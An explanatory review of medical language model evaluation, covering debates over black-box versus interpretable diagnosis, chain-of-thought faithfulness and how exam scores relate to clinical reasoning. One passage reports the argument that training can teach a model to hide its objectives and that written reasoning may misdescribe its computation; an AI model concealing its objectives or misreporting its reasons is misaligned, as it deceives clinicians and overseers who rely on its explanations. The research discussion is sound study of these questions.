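| What the result measures | Correct yes, no or maybe about an abstract | Similarity to an online doctor's wording | Correct choice among four options |
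| Test of diagnosis | None | Indirect, through similarity to doctors' replies | Partial, since some MedQA questions ask for a diagnosis |
| Written reasons | None in the PubMedQA format | Sometimes present; Li and colleagues did not score them | 44 explanations per exam question under ensemble refinement; physicians rated reasoning only in other, longer answers |
| Access | Public weights | Public weights, for academic research | Private weights; Google offered the related MedLM to cloud customers |

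## Four views on how much of the reasoning must be visible

The BioGPT, ChatDoctor and Med-PaLM 2 papers evaluate the models' answers but mostly do not explain how the models reached them. Researchers, doctors and philosophers disagree about how much that matters. Some would accept an opaque model that has been shown to work in practice. Others want written reasons that a clinician can check. A third group wants evidence that those reasons determined the answer, and a fourth wants a system whose steps people can read directly. Much of this debate began with older medical software, such as programs that classify skin lesions, and only some of the arguments apply to language models.

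### Validated results are enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium steadies mood, but both drugs helped patients. Plausible explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this belief was false.

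On this view, medicine should treat a diagnostic program like a drug and judge it by whether it works. The philosopher Alex John London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, adds that professionals overestimate their own skill at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue actuarial methods, which rely on statistics instead of judgement. If an opaque program finds more disease than a readable one, choosing the readable one leads to avoidable deaths. Some authors have called this choice a "lethal prejudice".

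Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, support the position with a theory they call computational reliabilism. According to this theory, physicians can justifiably believe an algorithm's results without seeing how it works, if evidence from outside the algorithm shows that it is reliable.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that examining a program's inner workings helps less than people think. Suppose program A sorts skin lesions into melanoma and other types, and nobody can follow its calculations. A second program, P, explains in readable terms that A relied on the size, shape and colour of the mole. But P may have left out variables that mattered to A. To trust P, the physician would need evidence that P is transparent, so P raises the same problem as A.

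The same doubt applies when a language model explains its own diagnosis, although A and P are the same model in that case. But a researcher can check P's explanation without understanding P. If P attributes the diagnosis to the colour of the mole, the researcher can change the colour in the picture and see whether A changes its answer. The argument is therefore a much stronger objection to taking explanations on trust than to testing them.

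HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports a related complaint from Boris Babic, I. Glenn Cohen and colleagues about explanations of single decisions. They describe "explainable" AI as fitting a readable function to the outputs of a black box, while the opaque function still makes the decisions. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximation can improve users' working understanding of a system, make clinicians and AI more accurate together and help clinicians justify what they do. Trials can settle at least the claim about accuracy.

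Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, raise a harder objection, that a physician can be justified in believing a reliable result without being justified in acting on it. Durán and Jongsma had already conceded that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for justified action. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they add that physicians should at least understand the input data and its quality and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable, though they need not become programmers.

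A physician can make that judgement for the man with painful urination without the model's reasons, because chlamydia obviously fits. The judgement is much harder when the model suggests something the physician had not considered, which is when the model's help would be most valuable.

Adoption is another problem. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretable systems against the charge that preferring them is a "lethal prejudice". In an earlier draft, they write that clinicians may prefer such systems to more accurate black boxes. No one benefits from an accurate program that clinicians avoid. Blackman, reviewing the arguments on both sides in 2025, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on whether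 a clinician makes the final decision.

This position is stricter than it may sound, and none of the three developers met its standard. It requires tests of the exact task for which clinicians will use a program, on data from varied settings, followed by trials against usual care and continued audits. Med-PaLM 2's exam score of 86.5 percent does not meet that standard, and neither does the similarity of ChatDoctor's answers to those of online doctors.

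### Written reasoning gives clinicians enough to check

A clinician who receives reasons with a diagnosis can check them for mistakes. In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could give reasons in the forms doctors use, and whether those reasons would help separate right answers from wrong ones.

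#### Five prompts for the same diagnosis

They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on MedQA questions that asked for a diagnosis. They left out questions from the first part of the US licensing examination, which relies heavily on memorised facts, and deleted the answer options so that the models had to name a disease themselves. They developed the prompts on 95 questions and kept 518 others for the test. Two physicians graded each answer without knowing each other's grades, and a third settled disagreements.

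One prompt was a conventional request for step-by-step deduction. Each of the other four imitated a way in which clinicians reason. All five contained the same two solved cases, with different explanations. In one case, an 80-year-old woman suddenly becomes breathless and drowsy after hip surgery and has petechiae, which are tiny bleeds in the skin. The answer is fat embolism, in which fat from the bone marrow blocks small blood vessels. The four clinical prompts explained it as follows:

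- Differential diagnosis: list pulmonary embolism, heart attack, blood loss and other candidates, then favor fat embolism because of the petechiae.
- Intuitive reasoning: name the findings that together suggest fat embolism.
- Analytic reasoning: trace how fat globules could cause the confusion, the petechiae and the breathlessness.
- Bayesian reasoning: start with a probability of 0.05 percent, raise it to 5 percent for the petechiae, to 10 percent for the confusion and to 60 percent for the recent surgery.

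The Bayesian explanation is laid out like a calculation but does not actually perform one. By Bayes' theorem, raising the probability of fat embolism from 0.05 percent to 5 percent implies that petechiae are about 105 times as common in patients with fat embolism as in those without it, and the example gives no basis for that ratio. The second Bayesian example diagnoses Dressler syndrome, an inflammation around the heart that can follow a heart attack, but its final probability of 55 percent is for "myocardial infarction", the heart attack itself.

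| Prompt | GPT-3.5, correct diagnoses | GPT-4, correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional chain of thought | 46% | 76% |
| Intuitive reasoning | 48% | 77% |
| Analytic reasoning | 40% | 78% |
| Differential diagnosis | 38% | 78% |
| Bayesian reasoning | 42% | 72% |

The analytic and differential diagnosis prompts did significantly worse than the conventional prompt for GPT-3.5, but none of the differences was significant for GPT-4. The procedures behind the two columns were not identical, because technical errors reduced GPT-4's test to 498 questions and Savage and colleagues used voting over several samples only for GPT-3.5.

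They also gave GPT-4 300 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It diagnosed 38 percent correctly with the conventional prompt and 34 percent with the differential diagnosis prompt, a difference that could be due to chance.

#### Do bad reasons accompany bad answers?

Savage and colleagues define interpretability as a property that lets a person explore qualitative relationships between a model's inputs and outputs. They claim that a rationale in clinical form lets the physician judge whether the answer is likely to be right.

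To support this claim, two of the team's physicians read the first 100 rationales that GPT-4 wrote with the differential diagnosis prompt, without seeing the question or the correct answer. They found false logic or inaccuracies in 65 percent of the rationales for wrong diagnoses, but in only 18 percent of those for correct ones.

With this prompt, GPT-4 was wrong 22 percent of the time in the full test. If the same rate held for these 100 answers, the chance of a wrong diagnosis would be about 50 percent when a doctor spotted an error in the rationale and about 11 percent when the doctor spotted none. A doctor can therefore get useful information from the rationale without looking inside the model. But two physicians found no mistake in the rationales for about a third of the wrong diagnoses. Because they had not seen the cases, they also could not notice if a rationale left out an important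 finding.

Savage and colleagues think clinical reasoning should have made GPT-4 more accurate, as it would a human, but it did not. They offer three possible reasons: GPT-4 may work inherently differently from doctors, it may have produced its explanations after reaching its answers, in whatever format the prompt requested, or it may already have reached the best accuracy that the vignettes allowed. They conclude that GPT-4 can imitate clinical reasoning but cannot apply it as a human does.

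Their case for written reasoning holds even if the rationales were written after the diagnosis, because it requires only that errors in the reasons and errors in the diagnosis tend to occur together. However, a developer who trained a model to write more convincing reasons could weaken that link without improving the diagnoses, so a result from GPT-4 in 2023 may not hold for a later model.

#### Are doctors any more transparent?

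In his 2025 essay *Are 'AI doctors' becoming more transparent than human ones?*, the ethicist Hazem Zohny distinguishes mechanistic transparency, which is insight into a system's inner workings, from reasoning transparency, which is the ability to communicate the steps and justifications behind an output in ordinary language. A doctor who talks through a decision has reasoning transparency, although nobody can read the decision from the doctor's brain.

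Zohny's example is AMIE, a Google system for clinical conversations. One part talks to the patient, and another analyses the case and recommends what to do next. AMIE lists the options it considered and cites clinical guidelines for its recommendations. When it advised on a suspected phaeochromocytoma, a tumour that releases adrenaline-like hormones, it cited a specific guideline from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England.

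He argues that AMIE does this more consistently than most doctors, who may judge by intuition and reconstruct their reasoning afterwards. If medicine accepts such explanations from doctors, it seems unfair to reject them from a model.

Zohny also reports a blinded comparison of AMIE with primary care physicians across three visits. AMIE's treatment recommendations followed guidelines in 89 to 93 percent of cases, compared with 75 to 81 percent for the physicians. Reviewers preferred AMIE's plan for themselves or their families in 42 percent of cases and the physician's in 8 percent. The patients were simulated, and the figures measure the quality of the plans, not whether the written reasoning led to them.

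Zohny takes seriously the possibility that AMIE's visible deliberation is partly a justification generated afterwards. He therefore gives more weight to the guideline citations, which a clinician can look up. This works well for questions such as choosing a drug for a known disease. But as with ChatDoctor's retrieved texts, a citation does not show what determined the diagnosis.

### Written reasons are not evidence until someone tests them

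Barez and colleagues think that researchers have accepted written reasoning too readily. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, whose abstracts mentioned chain of thought, and had GPT-4o sort them by how much they relied on chain of thought as an explanation. In 21.7 percent of the papers, the method or the safety argument would fail if the chain did not reflect the model's internal computation. Among medical papers, the share was 14 of 35, or 40 percent. With so few medical papers, sampling error alone could put the true share between about 26 and 56 percent, but the problem clearly extends beyond a few careless authors.

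Their suspicion has a technical basis. A language model processes many relationships at once, and several routes can lead to the same answer. A chain of thought is a single sequence of sentences, so it may describe one route and omit the others. To expose the omission, researchers need an intervention such as a removal test, in which they delete a finding or step that the model cited and see whether the answer changes.

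One objection comes from medicine. Suppose a model reaches the right diagnosis by copying from a similar case in its training data, then explains it with textbook knowledge. The explanation misdescribes the process, but it still helps a doctor verify the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues answer that doctors may trust such a model too much, and that its explanations could hide systematic errors. The results of Savage and colleagues partly support the objection, since false reasons did help to identify wrong answers. But an explanation that misdescribes the process could still mislead a doctor about the next patient.

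Other critics point out that a model may be unable to solve hard problems without writing out the steps, in which case the steps must contribute to the answer. Barez and colleagues accept this for some tasks and want researchers to check each task separately. Med-PaLM 2, for example, could answer most of its exam questions without written steps.

In a hint test, researchers add a suggestive cue to a question and check whether the model follows it and says so. Zaman and Srivastava, whom Barez and colleagues cite, caution that such tests can overstate how unfaithful models are. Barez and colleagues reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is dangerous. This reply is too hasty, because a clinician would treat a model that misreports its reasons in 2 percent of cases very differently from one that does so in 60 percent.

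Barez and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in removal tests. Deleting a step can leave a text unlike anything the model would normally write, so its answer may change because the text is strange rather than because the step mattered. Removing the culture result from a vignette seems a milder change, since real case notes often lack one.

Are they holding models to a higher standard than doctors? They admit that they are, and give three reasons:

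- Other evidence, such as official documents and licensing, allows people to cross-examine a human expert, whereas users often take a chain of thought as it stands.
- Training can teach a model to hide its objectives, deliberately or by accident, while people do not normally learn to separate their thoughts from their words in this way.
- Law and morality forbid arbitrary inspection of a person's thoughts, but researchers may inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it runs.

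The last reason shows that a higher standard is permissible, but not that patients need it. A better argument may be that models are easy to test. Researchers can't have a doctor diagnose the same man 200 times, with and without the culture result and with no memory of the earlier attempts, but they can do this with a model in minutes.

Barez and colleagues consider chain of thought useful for communicating with users and monitoring models, and do not want developers to abandon it. They ask that anyone who presents it as an explanation also report a test of its faithfulness.

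### The steps themselves must be readable

A neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Using the ranking to decide who could do without intensive care would have endangered these patients. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight given to asthma and correct it.

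Those who think validated results are enough respond that the network correctly predicted deaths under usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a question on which nobody had validated it. That is true, but a validation study would have exposed the danger only if someone had thought to look at patients with asthma separately. A readable weight for asthma gives people a reason to do that.

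In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued, as Barez and colleagues report, that developers in high-stakes fields should use inherently interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. Durán and Jongsma object that more transparent algorithms do not guarantee better explanations. But their argument about programs A and P does not apply to the simplest interpretable models. Anyone can follow the branches of a short decision tree that checks the urine for white cells and then checks the culture, so the tree needs no second program to describe it.

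Language models are much harder to read than short decision trees, so one option is to study their internals until researchers can understand them. Outsiders can attempt this with BioGPT and ChatDoctor, whose weights are public, but not with Med-PaLM 2. Another option is to have a different kind of program make the diagnosis. In *Critique of impure reason*, Sim and Chen propose two such designs.

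In the simpler design, a language model turns the patient's notes into a table, and a tree-based model makes the prediction from the table. Software then extracts readable decision rules. For the man with painful urination, the table might have columns for fever, white cells, culture result and recent unprotected sex. Sim and Chen acknowledge that the table may leave out some detail from the notes. The tree-based methods they name, such as random forests, also combine many trees, so a person can't simply read them from top to bottom.

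The other design joins a language model to a symbolic solver. The language model extracts diagnostic rules from clinical guidelines, and the solver, a program that applies explicit rules to coded facts about the patient, prints every inference. For example, a rule might call for a genetic test for chlamydia and gonorrhoea when a patient who recently had unprotected sex has white cells in the urine but a sterile culture.

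The solver's printout faithfully records the solver's own steps, but it does not explain how the language model chose the rules or coded the facts. If the language model recorded the sterile culture as "not done", the solver would apply the rules correctly to a false premise. A clinician could at least find that entry and correct it, which an ordinary chain of thought does not allow.

Readable rules can also be wrong. Sim and Chen illustrate deductive reasoning with a patient who has raised pressure in the skull, blurred vision and nausea. The patient's CT scan shows no bleeding or swelling, so they conclude that the patient does not have a brain aneurysm. But an aneurysm that has not burst may not cause bleeding, so the scan does not rule one out. A neurologist can spot this error quickly because the rule is explicit.

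Sim and Chen also discuss causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. In such a graph, arrows would lead from the Cancun trip to unprotected sex, then to infection, and then to white cells in the urine. This shows that the trip matters only because of what happened on it. Researchers have mainly used these graphs to check whether a model gets causes and effects right, by comparing its graph with one based on patient data. The graphs are a way to represent and assess reasoning, but they do not by themselves make a language model's diagnosis readable.

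The main objection to readable systems is that they may be less accurate. Sim and Chen reply that conventional methods are often sufficient, but note that graph and decision-tree approaches may do worse in ambiguous or complex cases, which are common in practice. Barez and colleagues describe a similar drawback for language models with deliberately simplified internals, which would have to be much larger to match ordinary ones. Sim and Chen's two designs are theoretical, and they report no trial of either, so the number of additional diagnoses the designs would miss is unknown.

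### Four questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much accuracy a patient should give up for an explanation. But much of it depends on four questions that experiments can address:

1. Do high exam scores show diagnostic reasoning? Anyone who relies on results needs them to hold for new patients. If accuracy drops when researchers reword a question or remove a familiar cue, the score was not good evidence of diagnostic ability.
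2. Do the reasons a model gives determine its diagnosis? If they usually do, clinicians can use them to predict when the model will fail. If not, the reasons can at best help to check the answer at hand.
3. Can researchers find the reasoning inside a model? Success would make it possible to check written reasons against the computation and would weaken the case for replacing language models with simpler systems.
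4. Do written explanations help clinicians catch wrong diagnoses? If they do, even unfaithful explanations may be worth having. If they mainly make wrong diagnoses more convincing, a bare answer could be safer.

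## Do high exam scores show diagnostic reasoning?

Med-PaLM 2 answered up to 86.5 percent of the MedQA test questions correctly, and some later models have scored above 90 percent on samples of those questions. A model could get such a score by working through each case, by recognizing which phrases usually go with which answers, or by some mixture of the two. Researchers have tried to tell these apart by changing the task while keeping the medical content the same.

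Whether high exam scores show diagnostic reasoning is a question of construct validity, psychologists' term for how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, warns that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

### Taking away the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician reviewed the changed questions and confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, answered both versions of these 68 questions.

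The question about the man with painful urination can illustrate the change, though it may not have been in the sample. Its options are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis. In the altered version, "None of the other answers" replaces chlamydia. Someone who has worked out that the man probably has chlamydia will choose the new option, and so will someone who only knows that the other three diseases don't fit. But if a model has learned to pick whichever sexually transmitted infection is listed when a case mentions a holiday and a casual partner, it will choose syphilis.

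| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 9 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 85% to 93% | 49% to 62% | 26, 34 and 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% | 38 |

Three models share a row because the paper's text and table differ on which model had which drop in score. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, whose scores dropped least, are reasoning models, trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering.

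The exact sizes of the drops call for some caution. DeepSeek-R1 lost six correct answers, and chance may account for part of that, because Bedi and colleagues report no control run in which the same model answers the unchanged questions again. Every bound of their confidence intervals is a multiple of 1/74, which suggests that the intervals come from 74 questions, not 68. But chance could hardly explain a loss of 26 correct answers out of 68.

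The altered format may be harder in itself, so Bedi and colleagues claim too much when they argue that, since the medicine has not changed, a model that truly reasons should score the same on both versions. A test-taker can answer an ordinary exam question by comparing four options and choosing the best, but the altered question also requires deciding whether any of the three remaining options is good enough. Models may also have been trained on many exam questions in which "none of the above" was only filler.

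Doctors might find the altered questions harder for the same reasons, but Bedi and colleagues did not test any doctors. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of a 38-point fall comes from poor reasoning and how much from the format. Another useful control would add "None of the other answers" to questions that still contain the right option. If a model avoided the phrase whether or not it was the correct answer, its problem would be with the phrase.

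The results also suggest that these models do more than recognize answers they have seen before. DeepSeek-R1 got 57 of the 68 altered questions right, even though the familiar answer was missing from all of them.

*Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* describes a prenatal diagnosis exam that both models and doctors took. On questions of factual recall, the models did at least as well as the two physicians, and ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every matching question correctly. On questions about a patient case, even the best model trailed the chief physician by as much as 25 percentage points. The chief physician answered the same questions, so a harder format is a less convincing explanation for the gap, though a single chief physician is a weak basis for comparison.

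Another test changes the order of the facts but keeps the medicine the same. The diagnosis shouldn't depend on whether the blood results come before or after the physical examination. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Hager and colleagues tested language models on 2,400 real patient cases and found them sensitive to both the amount and the order of the information. Doctors are prone to order effects too, but a multiple-choice score doesn't reveal this weakness in a model.

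### How far should a new finding shift the diagnosis?

Clinicians have to decide how much a new test result changes how likely a diagnosis is. Medical schools assess this skill with script concordance tests. Each item gives a short case, a hypothesis and a new finding. The student rates the finding's effect on the hypothesis from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no effect) to +2 (much more likely).

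These items have no single correct answer. As Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, explain, the score reflects how closely the student's judgements agree with those of a panel of experienced doctors. Under the usual rule, the credit for a rating is

(number of panel members who chose that rating) / (number who chose the most popular rating)

Suppose ten experts rate how a new finding, that an ordinary urine culture grows nothing, affects the hypothesis of gonorrhoea. Six choose +1, because the result makes a common bladder infection less likely. Three choose 0 and one chooses +2. A student who answers +1 gets 1 point, one who answers 0 gets 3/6, or 0.5, and one who answers +2 gets 1/6, or about 0.17. The student who answers +2 adjusts in the right direction but too far, and scores lower than the one who treats the finding as irrelevant.

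Some evidence suggests that the format measures a skill doctors gain with experience. Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009), in *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, gave one such test to 155 people. Medical students averaged 52 points, residents (doctors in specialist training) 71 and specialists 77.

In 2025 McCoy and colleagues built a benchmark of 750 items from ten international datasets and compared ten models with students, residents and attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents. According to Jiang and colleagues, even models optimised for reasoning scored much lower than they do on multiple-choice exams. That gap means little by itself, since specialists in radiation oncology averaged only 77 on their own test. The comparison with doctors is more informative. Pittman reports in *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician* that the models did better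 than medical students but worse than residents and attending physicians.

The models chose +2 and −2 too often and 0 too rarely. They had trouble recognizing when a new finding should not change the hypothesis. For the man with painful urination, this would be like treating his mother's rheumatoid arthritis as evidence for or against chlamydia. Jiang and colleagues suspect that training models to produce long chains of thought may lead them to commit too early.

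However, the extreme ratings might only reflect a different use of the scale, because its numbers don't correspond to fixed probabilities. A model and an expert might both estimate that a finding raises the probability of gonorrhoea from 20 to 40 percent, but the expert may rate this "more likely" and the model "much more likely". The model would then lose most of its credit even though the two estimates agree.

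Asking for probabilities avoids this problem. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) did this in one of the six experiments on OpenAI's o1 series of reasoning models in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. They gave o1-preview five primary care cases that 553 clinicians had answered in an earlier study and asked it to estimate the probability of disease before and after a test result. They then compared its estimates with reference values that an expert panel had drawn from the literature.

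The newer model did about as well as GPT-4, and slightly better overall. The clinicians' estimates varied much more widely than either model's. There were only five cases, but the results are evidence against treating overconfidence as a general property of language models. It may depend on the model and on how the question is posed.

### The first list and the final diagnosis

Doctors use the term premature closure for settling on one diagnosis while others should still be considered. The man with painful urination probably has chlamydia, but gonorrhoea remains possible and usually needs a different antibiotic. A model that answered only "chlamydia" would get full marks on MedQA, but a doctor who did the same might leave gonorrhoea untreated.

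Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested for this by presenting cases in stages. They ran 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, three times on each of 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each model first read about the patient's symptoms and had to pick out every condition that belonged in the differential diagnosis. It then answered questions about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment, with the earlier parts of the case still in view.

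The models did worst on the differential diagnosis and generally best on the final diagnosis. Rao and colleagues counted any answer that was not fully correct as a failure, and failure rates on the differential often exceeded 80 percent. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reported that all the models failed more than 80 percent of the time, but Rao and colleagues say only "often". Overall accuracy across all stages was between 81 and 90 percent, so a reader who saw only that figure would miss the weakness.

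The failure rate above 80 percent depends heavily on the scoring. A model received full credit for a differential only if it named every correct condition and no incorrect one. If a question has eight options and a model judges each correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect list is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17 percent, so the model fails 83 percent of the time. A model with the same skill would score far better on final diagnoses, which usually require only one correct choice.

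The paper's regression across all the models also supports this reading: accuracy on the differential was about 21 percentage points lower than on the final diagnosis. That gap is hard to reconcile with a failure rate above 80 percent on the differential and frequent success on the final diagnosis, unless the accuracy figures give credit for partly correct lists. The gap is still substantial, but it suggests lists with a few errors more than a general inability to produce them.

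Rao and colleagues conclude that doctors preserve uncertainty and gradually refine their differential, whereas language models "collapse prematurely" onto single answers. The failure rate alone can't establish this, because an answer fails whether it omits a condition or includes an extra one. A model that selected every option would also fail, even though that is the opposite of premature closure. To demonstrate premature closure, researchers would need to count omissions separately and check whether the model later recovers the conditions it left out.

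A first differential is harder than a final diagnosis because less information is available. In *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, the best model named the right disease in 42 percent of 104 difficult cases from the history and physical examination alone. With basic laboratory results and scans, the best score rose to 56 percent. Doctors also improve as results come in, so the question is whether models do worse than doctors at the same stage. Rao and colleagues did not test doctors and say their study was not designed for that comparison.

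They also left optional reasoning settings switched off to test what they call the base models. A hospital that bought such a system would probably switch them on. The models also had no access to web search or medical reference tools. Their results are therefore a baseline, as they acknowledge, and are weaker evidence of the best these models can do.

### A reasoning model in the emergency department

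Brodeur and colleagues compared o1, the full version of o1-preview, with two attending physicians, using the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and the physicians received the same text, which gave the information available at three stages: when a nurse first assessed the patient, when an emergency physician had completed an examination, and when the patient was admitted to a ward or to intensive care. The model and each physician separately listed likely diagnoses.

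The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes the procedure in more detail. (*Science* later published the paper without "superhuman" in the title.) Two other physicians read each patient's full record, including later visits, to determine the final diagnosis. They then scored the lists without knowing who had written them. A program expanded abbreviations and cut every list to five diagnoses, so that style would not reveal who wrote it. For most lists, both graders said they couldn't tell whether a doctor or a model had written them.

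The grades ran from 0 to 5, with 5 for a list that contained the exact diagnosis. The table shows how often each list earned a 4 or 5, meaning it contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

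o1's advantage was largest at the first stage, when the least was known. This suggests that language models can handle a case before all the results are in. At admission, a later stage, o1 was ahead of the better physician by only two patients out of 76.

These percentages should be read cautiously because the records contained the thinking of the staff who had treated the patient. Even at the first stage they included the nurse's presumptive diagnosis, and at later stages they included the doctors' assessments and plans. The model and the two physicians could draw on that work, so the test measures how well each can add to a colleague's notes. They also didn't have to decide which questions to ask the patient.

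In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro objects to describing the results as "emergency room decisions" because the task was to offer a second opinion on a list of diagnoses, not to manage a patient in real time. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, says in KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) that the model would probably have done worse on the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

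#### Scoring the written reasoning

Brodeur and colleagues also assessed o1-preview's explanations. They used 20 teaching cases, each in four stages, and asked the model for a problem representation, a ranked differential and a justification. Two physicians graded the 80 responses with R-IDEA, a 10-point scale for clinical notes. The scale covers a summary that interprets the case, a differential diagnosis, an explanation of the leading diagnosis, and a discussion of the alternatives.

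The model got a perfect score on 78 of its 80 responses. In an earlier study of the same cases, GPT-4 did so on 47 of 80, attending physicians on 28 of 80 and residents on 16 of 72.

This examines reasoning much more closely than a multiple-choice score does. But as Jiang and colleagues point out, R-IDEA measures how well someone has written the reasoning down. A doctor who considers and rejects tuberculosis without mentioning it will lose points, while a model that writes a paragraph about every alternative will gain them. A high score is therefore no evidence that the explanation is faithful.

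A similar doubt applies to another large gap in scores in the paper. On five cases about treatment and other next steps, the median score was 89 percent for o1-preview and 34 percent for physicians with ordinary reference sources. The commentator allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, argues that this gap cannot be cleanly attributed to the model's superiority. If a scoring scheme awards points for each sensible measure, thorough written answers score higher, and doctors who type answers for a study have little reason to be exhaustive.

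#### Why the results differ from Rao's

The two studies appeared in April 2026, less than three weeks apart, and seem to contradict each other. Much of the difference is probably because they counted different things.

A model that reads about the man with painful urination might list chlamydia, a bladder infection, tuberculosis, a kidney stone and an inflamed prostate. If he turns out to have chlamydia, Brodeur and colleagues would give the list 5 out of 5 because it contains the right diagnosis. The same list would fail under the rule that Rao and colleagues used because it leaves out gonorrhoea. The first score measures whether a model can find the disease, and the second measures whether it includes every diagnosis that a careful doctor would not yet rule out, so a model can be very good at one and mediocre at the other.

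Brodeur and colleagues came closer to what Rao and colleagues tested when they counted how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses the model included at the first stage of 18 teaching cases. These are conditions so dangerous that a doctor must consider them even if they are unlikely. In the median case, o1-preview listed 92 percent of them, which was not significantly better than GPT-4, the attending physicians or the residents. So the model's lead over doctors disappeared, or became too small to detect, on the task that most resembles keeping several diagnoses under consideration. The model was not significantly worse than the doctors either, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models settle on one diagnosis where a clinician would not.

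The choice of model matters less than it might appear, since Rao and colleagues also tested o1 among their 21 models. Training for reasoning seems to help. In Rao's study, the models that developers advertise for reasoning averaged 0.76 on a summary score across the five types of question, compared with 0.67 for the others. The scores of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini also fell less than those of other models when Bedi and colleagues removed the right answers.

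### From exam questions to patients' notes

If exam scores reflect diagnostic ability, they should predict how well a model does with real patients. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues tested this at a large academic medical center. They took MedQA questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis. For each question, they found ten notes in which a physician had recorded the same drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan. They then gave seven models both the exam questions and the matching cases.

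All seven models did worse on the real cases. GPT-4 fell from 71 percent on MedQA to 28 percent, and Llama 3 fell from 54 to 48 percent. GPT-4 had the second-highest exam score but came sixth on the real cases, where Llama 3 came first. The rank correlation between the models' two scores is close to zero.

Alaa and colleagues also calculated α, the probability that a model gets a real case right if it answered the matching exam question correctly. For GPT-4, α was 29 percent, hardly more than its 28 percent accuracy on all the real cases. They conclude that a correct exam answer does not strongly predict success with a similar patient.

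For some of the other models, their own figures point to a closer link than this suggests. The telling comparison is between α and the model's accuracy on real cases when it got the exam question wrong. Alaa and colleagues do not report the second number, but if all their percentages refer to the same questions, it follows from the others:

accuracy after a wrong exam answer = (overall real accuracy − α × exam accuracy) / (1 − exam accuracy)

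For GPT-4 this gives about 26 percent after a wrong answer and 29 percent after a right one, so its exam answers carried almost no information. The gap is larger for Llama 3 (about 39 and 56 percent) and for Orpomed, a smaller medical model (about 11 and 38 percent). An exam question can therefore help show whether a particular model knows a particular piece of medicine, even when it is a poor way to rank models.

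GPT-4's results are also the hardest to interpret, because it often gave no answer to the real cases. These refusals are different from wrong diagnoses, and a different prompt might have prevented many of them. The matching of notes to exam questions was crude, because a note that mentions a drug in its plan doesn't necessarily involve the same problem as the exam question. MedQA questions also list possible answers, and the notes do not. Adding more options to the exam questions lowered every model's score, so some of the drop on real cases must come from having no list. Alaa and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, and its results don't support a much stronger claim.

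### What a score supports

A high MedQA score is good evidence that a model will do well on new questions of the same kind. It is also fairly good evidence that the model can retrieve the medical knowledge those questions require, because the best models still answered many altered questions correctly.

An exam score does not show how well a model will perform when the task changes. In the experiment by Bedi and colleagues, two models each answered 63 of the 68 original questions correctly, but on the altered questions one got 57 right and the other 40.

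A high exam score also doesn't show whether a model notices when it cannot answer. Every MedQA question has a correct option, but a real patient's notes may not contain enough information for any diagnosis. Griot and colleagues state their view of this problem in the title of a 2025 paper, *Large language models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*. Metacognition here means judging the limits of one's own knowledge. Rao and colleagues cite the paper to support their criticism that exam formats misrepresent the demands of clinical work, including handling uncertainty.

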